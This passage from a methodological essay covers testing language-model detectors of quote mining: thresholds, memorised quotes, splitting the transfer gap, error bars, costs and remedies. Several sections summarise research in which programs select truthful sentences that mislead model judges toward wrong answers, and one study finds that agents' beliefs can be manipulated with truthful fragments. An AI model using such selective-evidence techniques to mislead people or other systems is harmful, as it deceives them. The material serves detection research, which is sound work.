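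Annotators will disagree about some excerpts, and those excerpts can change which detector scores best. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, re-examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and judged 159 (9.1%) ambiguous and 117 (6.7%) mislabelled. After they removed the ambiguous examples and corrected the mislabelled ones, MiniCheck, a small specialised fact-checker, fell from second to fifth among nine models.

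Seo and colleagues saved labour by using language models to find suspicious labels. People checked only the 344 examples where at least one of four models disagreed with the label and three further checks found nothing wrong with that model's reasoning. Each example took about four minutes to check. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it can't catch a wrong label that all four models agree with. I expect such errors to matter for mined quotes, which are designed to look convincing, so people should also recheck a random sample.

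### Setting the threshold

The developer sets the threshold t to the lowest value at which the detector flags no more than 5% of the fair excerpts from the sources set aside in step 4. The developer sets a separate threshold for the deletion test in the same way, using harmless deletions, and then keeps both thresholds fixed. *CyberCane* (2026), a study of phishing detection, similarly set its thresholds using only legitimate emails from the original data, then reported the actual false alarm rate on new data.

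Reporting the actual false alarm rate matters because it can differ a lot from the target. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested a detector of images altered to fool a classifier. With a target of 5% and only 100 harmless images for choosing the threshold, the false alarm rate averaged 5.25% but exceeded 8% in the worst twentieth of repetitions. Heavy noise or pixelation in harmless images also raised it. The fair excerpts should therefore be numerous and resemble the quotations the detector will be used on.

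AUC can't replace recall at a fixed false alarm rate. In *How fine a change can moments see?* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in data, one detector with an AUC near 0.7 caught 6% of the changes at a 5% false alarm rate and none at 1%.

Picking t or w on the real test excerpts will make the gap look smaller than it is, though developers may be tempted to do so because real excerpts are scarce. Rewriting the prompt after each real score has the same effect more slowly. Fact-checking research often tunes thresholds to the benchmark. *FactCG* (2025) chose a separate threshold for each dataset, using validation examples from that dataset, and found that a single threshold gave different results. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that specialised fact-checkers scored lower without such tuning. It is safer to write down the analysis in advance, as *CyberCane* did, and run the real test once.

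### Quotes the model already knows

The developer can test for memorisation by giving the model the excerpt and the claim without the source, and asking whether the author held that view. Models often do better than chance on such questions. In *ClaimCheck* (2025), GPT-4o judged 53.2% of claims correctly with no evidence, while the paper's system reached 76.4% with web evidence. The six models that Niwa and colleagues tested had macro F1 scores between 0.444 and 0.600 from memory, compared with 0.313 for random guessing.

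Memorized quotes can raise or lower a detector's measured recall. A detector that asks whether a quote misleads will have higher recall on famous quotes, but the rule of scoring twice could have lower recall. A model that has memorized Darwin's reply might give the "absurd" sentence only 0.20 on its own. Restoring the context then can't lower the score by more than 0.30, so the rule would miss the quote even though the model interprets it correctly.

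A second check is to have the model continue the source word for word from the excerpt. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found strong memorisation of passages from the King James Bible and from speeches by Malcolm X and Barack Obama, but no memorisation of four comparison books published after the models' release. Mined quotes from sources newer than the model would be valuable in a test set.

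A new claim about an old source doesn't give the same protection. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng et al., 2026) collected 901 claims published between October and December 2025 and had six models write a fact-check of each from memory. It then compared the evidence in these fact-checks with the evidence in the published ones. Depending on the model, the evidence matched closely on all three similarity measures for 17% to 29% of the claims. One of these claims said that an English town had cancelled its New Year fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. The claim dates from December 2025, but the event happened in 2022 and was widely reported.

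Every model scored higher on the claims it seemed to know, by 2 to 11 points of macro F1. Gemini 3.0 Flash did best on the familiar claims, and GPT-5.2 did best on the others. The matching is rough, since two of the similarity measures agreed with human judgements only 76% and 82% of the time. A developer should therefore report recall both with and without the familiar excerpts, instead of discarding them without saying so.

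Web search creates a related problem, because the detector may find a page that debunks the quote. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) compared how models performed when given the claim alone, web search, or selected evidence, to separate what each contributes. A test of context expansion should turn off search or block fact-checking sites. Niwa and colleagues excluded two such sites from their evidence for this reason.

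### Splitting the gap: an invented example

Suppose the test set has 200 sources. Each supplies one real mined quote and five misleading deletions, so there are 200 mined quotes and 1,000 deletions. The false alarm rate is 5% on both tests.

| Where the missing context lies | Deletions caught | Recall | Real excerpts caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clause in the same sentence | 630 of 700 | 0.90 | 24 of 30 | 0.80 |
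| An adjacent sentence | 188 of 250 | 0.75 | 32 of 50 | 0.64 |
| A distant passage | 15 of 50 | 0.30 | 26 of 120 | 0.22 |
| All | 833 of 1,000 | 0.83 | 82 of 200 | 0.41 |

The transfer gap is 0.83 − 0.41 = 0.42. To split it, the developer weights the detector's recall on each kind of deletion by that kind's share of omissions in real excerpts. The weighted sum is 0.50, the recall expected on real excerpts if only the mix of omissions had changed.

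The two parts of the gap are then:

- from the mix: 0.83 − 0.50 = 0.33
- from lower recall within each kind: 0.50 − 0.41 = 0.09

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the same two-part formula for any drop in a model's performance. It then searches for subgroups with especially large drops, which an average can hide. The order of the calculation slightly changes the size of the two parts. They come to 0.32 and 0.10 if the developer instead applies the deletion shares to the real recalls.

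The split works only for kinds of omission that occur in both tests. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) therefore compare performance only on the cases that the two datasets share, and count the rest separately. In one of their examples, a model that predicts employment was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. If Maryland has groups of people that hardly occur in the West Virginia data, nobody can say how well the model would have done on them in West Virginia. Similarly, if the deletion program never joins passages from different pages, there is no deletion recall to compare with the real recall on joined excerpts, so the results for those excerpts need to be reported separately.

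### How certain is the result?

If every item were independent, the standard error of the gap would be:

√(0.83 × 0.17 / 1,000 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 200) = 0.037

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 0.07, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.49. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 real excerpts. Increasing their number to about 475 would reduce the margin to 0.05, but even a million deletions would hardly narrow the interval.

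The items aren't independent, because excerpts from the same source tend to be easy or hard together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that accounting for such groups can triple the standard error. If the 200 real excerpts came from only 50 sources, and the detector always caught either all or none from each source, the margin would be at least 0.14. With one real excerpt per source, the developer can account for the grouping by subtracting each source's real result (1 if caught, 0 if missed) from the share of its five deletions that the detector caught, then calculating the interval from those 200 differences. This also takes advantage of the pairing, since a source that is hard in both tests adds little to the difference.

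Miller's formulas assume a large sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such formulas are unreliable below a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is more reliable in small samples. For the overall gap here, a method based on Wilson intervals also gives about 0.35 to 0.49. The choice of method matters more for the separate kinds of omission. The Wilson interval for the 24 clauses caught out of 30 runs from 0.63 to 0.90, so the recall of 0.80 is only a rough estimate. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, includes established methods for paired and grouped results.

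The split is less certain than the total. If we treat the real shares as exact, the 0.09 from lower recall within each kind has a margin of about 0.10, so it could be zero. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 50 distant deletions, whose recall of 0.30 gets a weight of 60%. Adding 450 more distant deletions would cut the margin to about 0.07, provided the developer still gives distant deletions as a group a weight of 5% when calculating overall recall on the deletion test.

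These intervals don't account for disputed labels. If annotators disagree about 20 of the 200 real excerpts, recall on the other 180 could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.46, depending on how many of the 20 the detector caught.

### When few quotes are mined

The test set has far more mined quotes than ordinary writing does. Suppose the detector checks 10,000 quotes, of which 2% are mined.

| | Number of quotes | Flagged |
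|---|---|---|
| Mined | 200 | 82 |
| Fair | 9,800 | 490 |

Only 82 of the 572 flags are correct, a precision of 14%. The deletion test would have led the developer to expect 166 correct flags and a precision of 25%.

The true share of mined quotes is unknown and surely varies. As a rough comparison, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* describes an early study by De Lacey and colleagues, who found quotation errors in 15% of 300 references and considered 6.3% of the 300 seriously misleading. If 6.3% of quotes were mined, the detector's precision would be about 36%. A developer should therefore report precision for several plausible shares.

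### Plotting recall against cost

To see whether reading more of the source closes the gap, the developer can plot recall against the number of tokens the detector reads per excerpt, with one line for deletions and one for real excerpts. A logarithmic token axis keeps both small windows and whole books visible. Each window size needs its own threshold, because adding text can also lower the scores of fair excerpts.

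The recall figures below are invented, and the row for w = 20 is the detector from the example. Costs assume 25 tokens per sentence, a source of 127,000 tokens (the average length of the novels in Karpinska and colleagues' study) and $5 per million input tokens. *llm api pricing*, a comparison from July 2026, lists that price for both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Text read | Tokens per excerpt | Recall on deletions | Recall on real excerpts | Input cost per 1,000 excerpts |
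|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2 | 125 | 0.76 | 0.27 | $0.63 |
| w = 20 | 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.41 | $5 |
| w = 200 | 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.52 | $50 |
| Whole source | 127,000 | 0.82 | 0.60 | $635 |

Raising w from 20 to 200 adds 0.11 to recall on real excerpts but only 0.01 on the deletion test, so the deletion test alone would favor w = 20. If 2% of quotes are mined, moving to w = 200 costs about $20 for each additional mined quote caught, and moving from there to the whole source costs about $370 for each additional one. Human review may cost more than the model. At $7.50 per check, reviewing the 49 false alarms in every 1,000 excerpts would cost about $370.

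Prices depend on the provider and the length of the source. *llm api pricing* lists double the input price for GPT-5.6 Sol above 272,000 tokens and for Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000. It lists no such surcharge for Anthropic's models, and Willison (2026) noted in March that Anthropic charged its standard price for up to a million tokens on two models. But Anthropic's newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens, so the developer should count tokens separately for each model.

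Checking several excerpts from one source is much cheaper if the provider stores the text between requests. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists reading stored text at a tenth of the input price, so 20 excerpts from one novel would cost about $2 instead of $12.70. Anthropic also charges half price for requests that can wait to run in a batch. According to Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching*, the stored text has to match exactly, so the source should come first in the prompt, before the excerpt and the claim.

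A useful addition to the plot is the detector's recall when it receives only the excerpt and the undermining passages that the annotators recorded, as a rough ceiling for what reading more of the source could achieve. In a similar comparison by Niwa and colleagues, six models scored between 0.691 and 0.770 with only the deciding passage, and between 0.458 and 0.705 when they had to find it among extracts from up to ten pages. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost some accuracy when given a longer extract of the page instead of the passage, but almost no more when they also had to choose among pages.

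## What narrows the gap?

A remedy is worth having only if it raises recall on human-selected excerpts without raising the false alarm rate, because the transfer gap would also shrink if a detector got worse at detecting deletions. The evidence for all four main candidates comes from related tasks such as question answering and citation checking, not from real mined quotes.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost |
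|---|---|---|
| Make synthetic excerpts by selection | The test and training material | People to check that the excerpts mislead |
| Train on some human-selected excerpts | What the detector learns from | Finding the excerpts and reading their sources |
| Search or read the whole source | The text the detector sees | Tokens, and possibly false alarms |
| Infer what the excerpt implies | The claim the detector checks | Wrong guesses about the implication |

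### Picking sentences instead of deleting them

A program can imitate a quote miner more closely if it leaves the text alone and only chooses which part to show. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) built such a program in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, though they wanted it to help people answer questions. They used RACE and DREAM, two sets of English exams for Chinese students, in which teachers had written plausible wrong answers. The method has four steps.

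1. Train a "judge" model to answer the exam questions from full passages.
2. Assign one answer, right or wrong, to a second program called an agent.
3. Have the agent show the judge each sentence of the passage on its own, and keep the one that makes the assigned answer most probable.
4. If a longer excerpt is needed, keep adding whichever sentence raises that probability most.

Step 3 as a formula:

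chosen sentence = argmaxₛ p(a | s, q)

Here a is the assigned answer, q is the question with its answer options, and s is any sentence in the passage. In one DREAM dialogue, a man predicts that machines will become hard to tell from humans. The right answer is that the speakers are discussing possible changes in the future. The agent for the wrong answer "People's imagination" found a sentence that made the judge over 99% confident in it. (At one point the man does call his prediction "only my personal imagination".)

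Some agents skipped the search and learned to predict how the judge would react to each sentence. Perez and colleagues showed people the question, the options and one sentence, without the passage. The table shows how often people chose the agent's answer when that answer was wrong.

| Who picked the sentence | RACE | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no sentence shown) | 15.8% | 28.4% |
| People | 30.4% | 33.5% |
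| Agent searching by word similarity (fastText) | 24.7% | 24.5% |
| Agent searching with a large BERT judge | 29.9% | 38.7% |
| Agent predicting the judge's probability | 31.1% | 36.3% |

The better agents misled people about as often as humans who picked sentences did. But even on RACE, people avoided the wrong answer about 69% of the time. Many of the chosen sentences would therefore make poor test items.

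The exam's answer key shows that the full passage doesn't support the wrong answer, which is half of the label. The other half is whether the sentence seems to support that answer, and readers who haven't seen the passage need to judge this. A developer could keep only the items on which most of these readers choose the wrong answer. Perez and colleagues measured such choices but did not use them to filter the items.

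Their passages were also short, about 18 sentences on average for the RACE questions that people answered, so the context was never far away. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) later used longer sources, science fiction stories with a median length of roughly 7,000 tokens. Models such as GPT-4-Turbo argued for assigned answers to questions about the stories. They could quote the story, and a program marked a quote as verified only if it matched the text exactly. Khan and colleagues chose questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated unambiguous, so the labels should be good.

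Khan and colleagues tested a condition in which a single model argued for either the right or the wrong answer to a judge that couldn't see the story. When they generated more arguments and kept the most persuasive, the models defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones, and a GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate. A developer could use the same method to make harder test items, keeping the quotes and discarding the arguments around them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes suitable questions, which are hard to answer from a small quote but easy for someone who understands the whole story.

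Newer models are still easy to mislead with true material. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* and found that most of them usually accepted unsupported claims suggested by a selection of truthful fragments.

The main objection to machine-made selections is that an agent may pick sentences that exploit a quirk of its judge. Every agent in the 2019 experiment was most convincing to the judge it targeted. On RACE, the agent that searched with the smaller BERT judge misled people 28.4% of the time, less often than the agent that only learned to predict that judge. Using several different judges and then filtering with human readers should remove most of the sentences that exploit such quirks.

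But the filter can't add forms of quote mining that the agent never produces. A program that picks whole sentences won't drop an "if" clause, join fragments that are a hundred pages apart, or misdescribe an accurate quote when introducing it. Neither Perez and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues trained a quote-mining detector on the selected text, so its value as training material is unknown.

### Adding a few human examples

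In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) tested how many human examples a mostly synthetic training set needs, using eight datasets for fact-checking and question answering. They had GPT-3.5 write new examples from the same evidence texts, then trained Llama 3 8B on different mixtures of human and synthetic examples, keeping the total number fixed. On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it much more. Training sets of 5,000 examples reliably gave better results with 125 human examples than with none.

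The test examples were human-made, so this is evidence of a gain on human data. To check whether the human examples helped only because they shared quirks with the test set, Ashok and May trained models on some fact-checking datasets and tested them on another. Accuracy still fell as the synthetic share rose. But the people who wrote the human examples were writing ordinary claims and questions, not trying to mislead anyone with an excerpt.

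Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples it takes to match 200 human ones. The average was about 17,700 on WANLI, an entailment dataset, but only about 1,200 on FEVER, where extra data soon stopped helping. On WANLI, a human example is therefore worth buying if it costs less than about 88 times as much as a synthetic one. On FEVER, the limit is about 6 times.

Suppose a synthetic excerpt costs 30 cents, which covers three judgements at the price Atanasova and colleagues paid. A professional check costs $7.50, or 25 times as much, so labelling an already collected quote would be worthwhile at WANLI's rate but not at FEVER's. Finding a new mined quote by checking every quotation costs about $375 under the earlier assumptions, or 1,250 times as much as a synthetic excerpt. Quotes found this way are too expensive for training and should go into the test set.

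A small experiment with real citation errors had less encouraging results. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on part of a set of 222 real citations, using the cited paper's abstract and ten sentences from its full text. Macro F1 rose from 37.9 to 50.7. F1 for citations that contradicted their source rose from 0 to 23.7, which is still poor. On SciFact, a larger dataset of scientific claims, the same model reached a macro F1 of 86.5 after training. In a version of the experiment that used only abstracts, the model trained on real citations scored 52.4 on its own training examples, so it had not learned the distinction even there.

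Suitable examples written by people are scarce. Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, annotated citations to 100 highly cited papers by hand. These could supply some examples, but citations usually paraphrase rather than quote. The headline dataset from Song and colleagues leaves out exact quotes. Wu and colleagues found so few public datasets of miscitations that they made one by adding artificial citations to half of a sample of computer science papers. Some of the artificial citations are to an unrelated paper from another field, so a model could detect them from the topic alone.

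Any small set is also likely to be narrow. A detector trained on 125 creationist quotes might learn mainly about fossils. Similarly, after Goyal and Durrett's detectors were trained on real errors from one news collection, they did well on that collection but badly on another. The remedy is to draw the training examples from many subjects and test the detector on a collection that contributed none of them. If recall also rises on that collection, the detector has learned more than the subject matter of its training examples.

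### Searching or reading the whole source

A larger training set can't help a detector that never sees the undermining passage. One way to find it is to have a model read the source sentence by sentence, as in *VeriTrail* (2025), a method for tracing unsupported statements in text that models generate:

1. Split the source into sentences and give each a number.
2. Prompt a model to return the numbers of all sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false.
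3. If the source is too long for one prompt, divide the sentences among several prompts.
4. Discard any number that doesn't exist, and look up the rest.

The model can't invent evidence this way, and a person can check a few sentences instead of a book. The wording in step 2 is too strict for quote mining. The chloroquine study's mention of cell cultures, for example, doesn't strongly imply that the drug fails in patients. The prompt should ask for anything that weakens the claim or limits where it applies.

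Ranking passages by similarity and reading only the best matches would cost less. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, divides documents into chunks of about 1,000 tokens and retrieves the relevant ones. This cut token costs by more than 80% while accuracy stayed the same or improved. At that rate, checking 1,000 excerpts against whole novels would cost about $127 instead of $635. However, only 5 of the 100 human-labelled claims in *DEER* were unsupported, so its accuracy is little evidence of how often the search misses undermining passages. On MissciPlus, even the best similarity search missed 39% of the reasoning gaps.

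Giving models the full text has had mixed results. When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen-Plus, a 2025 model, the complete cited paper instead of selected sentences, its F1 on contradicted citations fell from about 19 to 11. Most newer models lost little accuracy on long texts in experiments by Ghafoor and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues, but neither experiment shows how many fair excerpts such models would flag.

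An older experiment does include fair citations. *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2024) tested GPT-4o on 250 real citations, 112 of them unsupported and 124 fully supported. The last column is 100% minus the published accuracy on fully supported citations.

| Text given to GPT-4o | Unsupported citations identified | Fair citations not accepted as fully supported |
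|---|---|---|
| Title | 90.2% | 70.2% |
| Title and abstract | 92.0% | 86.3% |
| Title, abstract and three excerpts | 86.6% | 65.3% |
| Title and PDF, with a search tool | 83.9% | 41.1% |

GPT-4o had somewhat lower recall with the PDF than with the abstract, but its false alarm rate fell by more than half. A detector that sees too little of the source may flag fair excerpts because their support is elsewhere in it, so reading more can help it clear fair excerpts as well as catch misleading ones. Even a 41% false alarm rate is far too high, but it overstates the problem, because models that rejected many fair citations mostly labelled them "partially" supported, and a detector could ignore that verdict.

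Many of the objections were pedantic. One paper gave copper as an example of a catalyst while introducing a class of chemicals, and GPT-4 Turbo flagged the citation because the cited article didn't mention copper. A model that searches a whole book for something that weakens a claim will nearly always find a small difference like this.

One approach is to require the model to justify each conflict it reports. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, searched OpenAI's rules for its models for pairs that conflict. Exceptions or examples elsewhere in the document resolve many apparent conflicts. Their system therefore reports a conflict only if it can describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules apply to it and show that the context doesn't resolve the conflict. People confirmed 5 of its 13 reports, the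 highest precision of the six methods compared, at a cost of $11.12 per confirmed conflict.

Five conflicts in one document are little evidence, and finding contradictory rules is only analogous to detecting quote mining. But a quote-mining detector could follow the same principle. It could quote the passage that undermines the excerpt, state which reading of the excerpt that passage rules out, and check that nothing else in the source restores that reading.

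Another approach is to let a second model argue for the other answer. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges were 78% accurate with one advocate and 88% accurate when a second could also quote the story. Model judges' accuracy rose from 54% to 76%. The judges had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, so they couldn't have become more accurate by distrusting everything. The result is encouraging for searching the source, although models rather than people picked the misleading quotes.

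### Asking what the excerpt implies

Sometimes the claim printed beside an excerpt is accurate and the false claim is only implied. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives an example from a conservative German newspaper's report of a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The newspaper wrote that only half of the respondents considered ARD's programmes politically balanced, while 22% rated them as tending to the left. It left out the 19% who considered ARD conservative.

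A detector that checks the printed figures would find nothing wrong. A better one would work in three steps:

1. Infer the implied claim, that the public thinks ARD leans left.
2. Ask which missing facts would change that impression, such as the share of people who think it leans right.
3. Search the poll for those facts and score the implied claim again.

The second step gives the search a definite target. Here the excerpt contains a clue, because half plus 22% leaves more than a quarter of the respondents unaccounted for.

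TRACER similarly improved the detection of real political half-truths, but it used missing facts that a journalist had already found. *RCMN* (2026), a benchmark of misleading public messages, gives models only the claim and some context. The models can often infer how readers are likely to interpret a message but are much less reliable at identifying how it misleads, particularly when that depends on omitted information. This suggests using a model's guess about the implication to guide a search of the source rather than as a verdict.

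The guess may also be unfair to the person who quoted the excerpt. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studies enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated part. In one example, a tweeter doesn't want a COVID vaccine because they would like to have babies, which assumes that the vaccine causes infertility. That premise is easy to guess, but others are open to subjective or distorted readings. The paper builds on a framework that accepts a reconstruction only if the stated and unstated premises together entail the conclusion, and five people voted on each item in its data. A detector could borrow both safeguards by running the inference several times, keeping only the implications that recur, and showing them to the user.

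Models also seem to underuse labels for selective truth. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) offered models acting as judges a "conflicting" verdict, which covers claims that are literally true but omit context that would change the impression they give. The judges used it less than their instructions warranted. A detector that scores the implied claim twice avoids this problem because it doesn't use such a label.

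### Choosing where to start

The developer can use its test results to choose which remedy to try first. In the invented example with 200 mined quotes, the detector missed 118, and for 94 of those the missing context was in a distant passage. Searching the source is the obvious first choice there, because it addresses most of the misses and needs no new training data.

Before paying for that search, the developer should give the detector the undermining passages directly and measure its recall on those 94 excerpts. If recall is still low, the money is better spent on inferring the implied claim or training on human examples.
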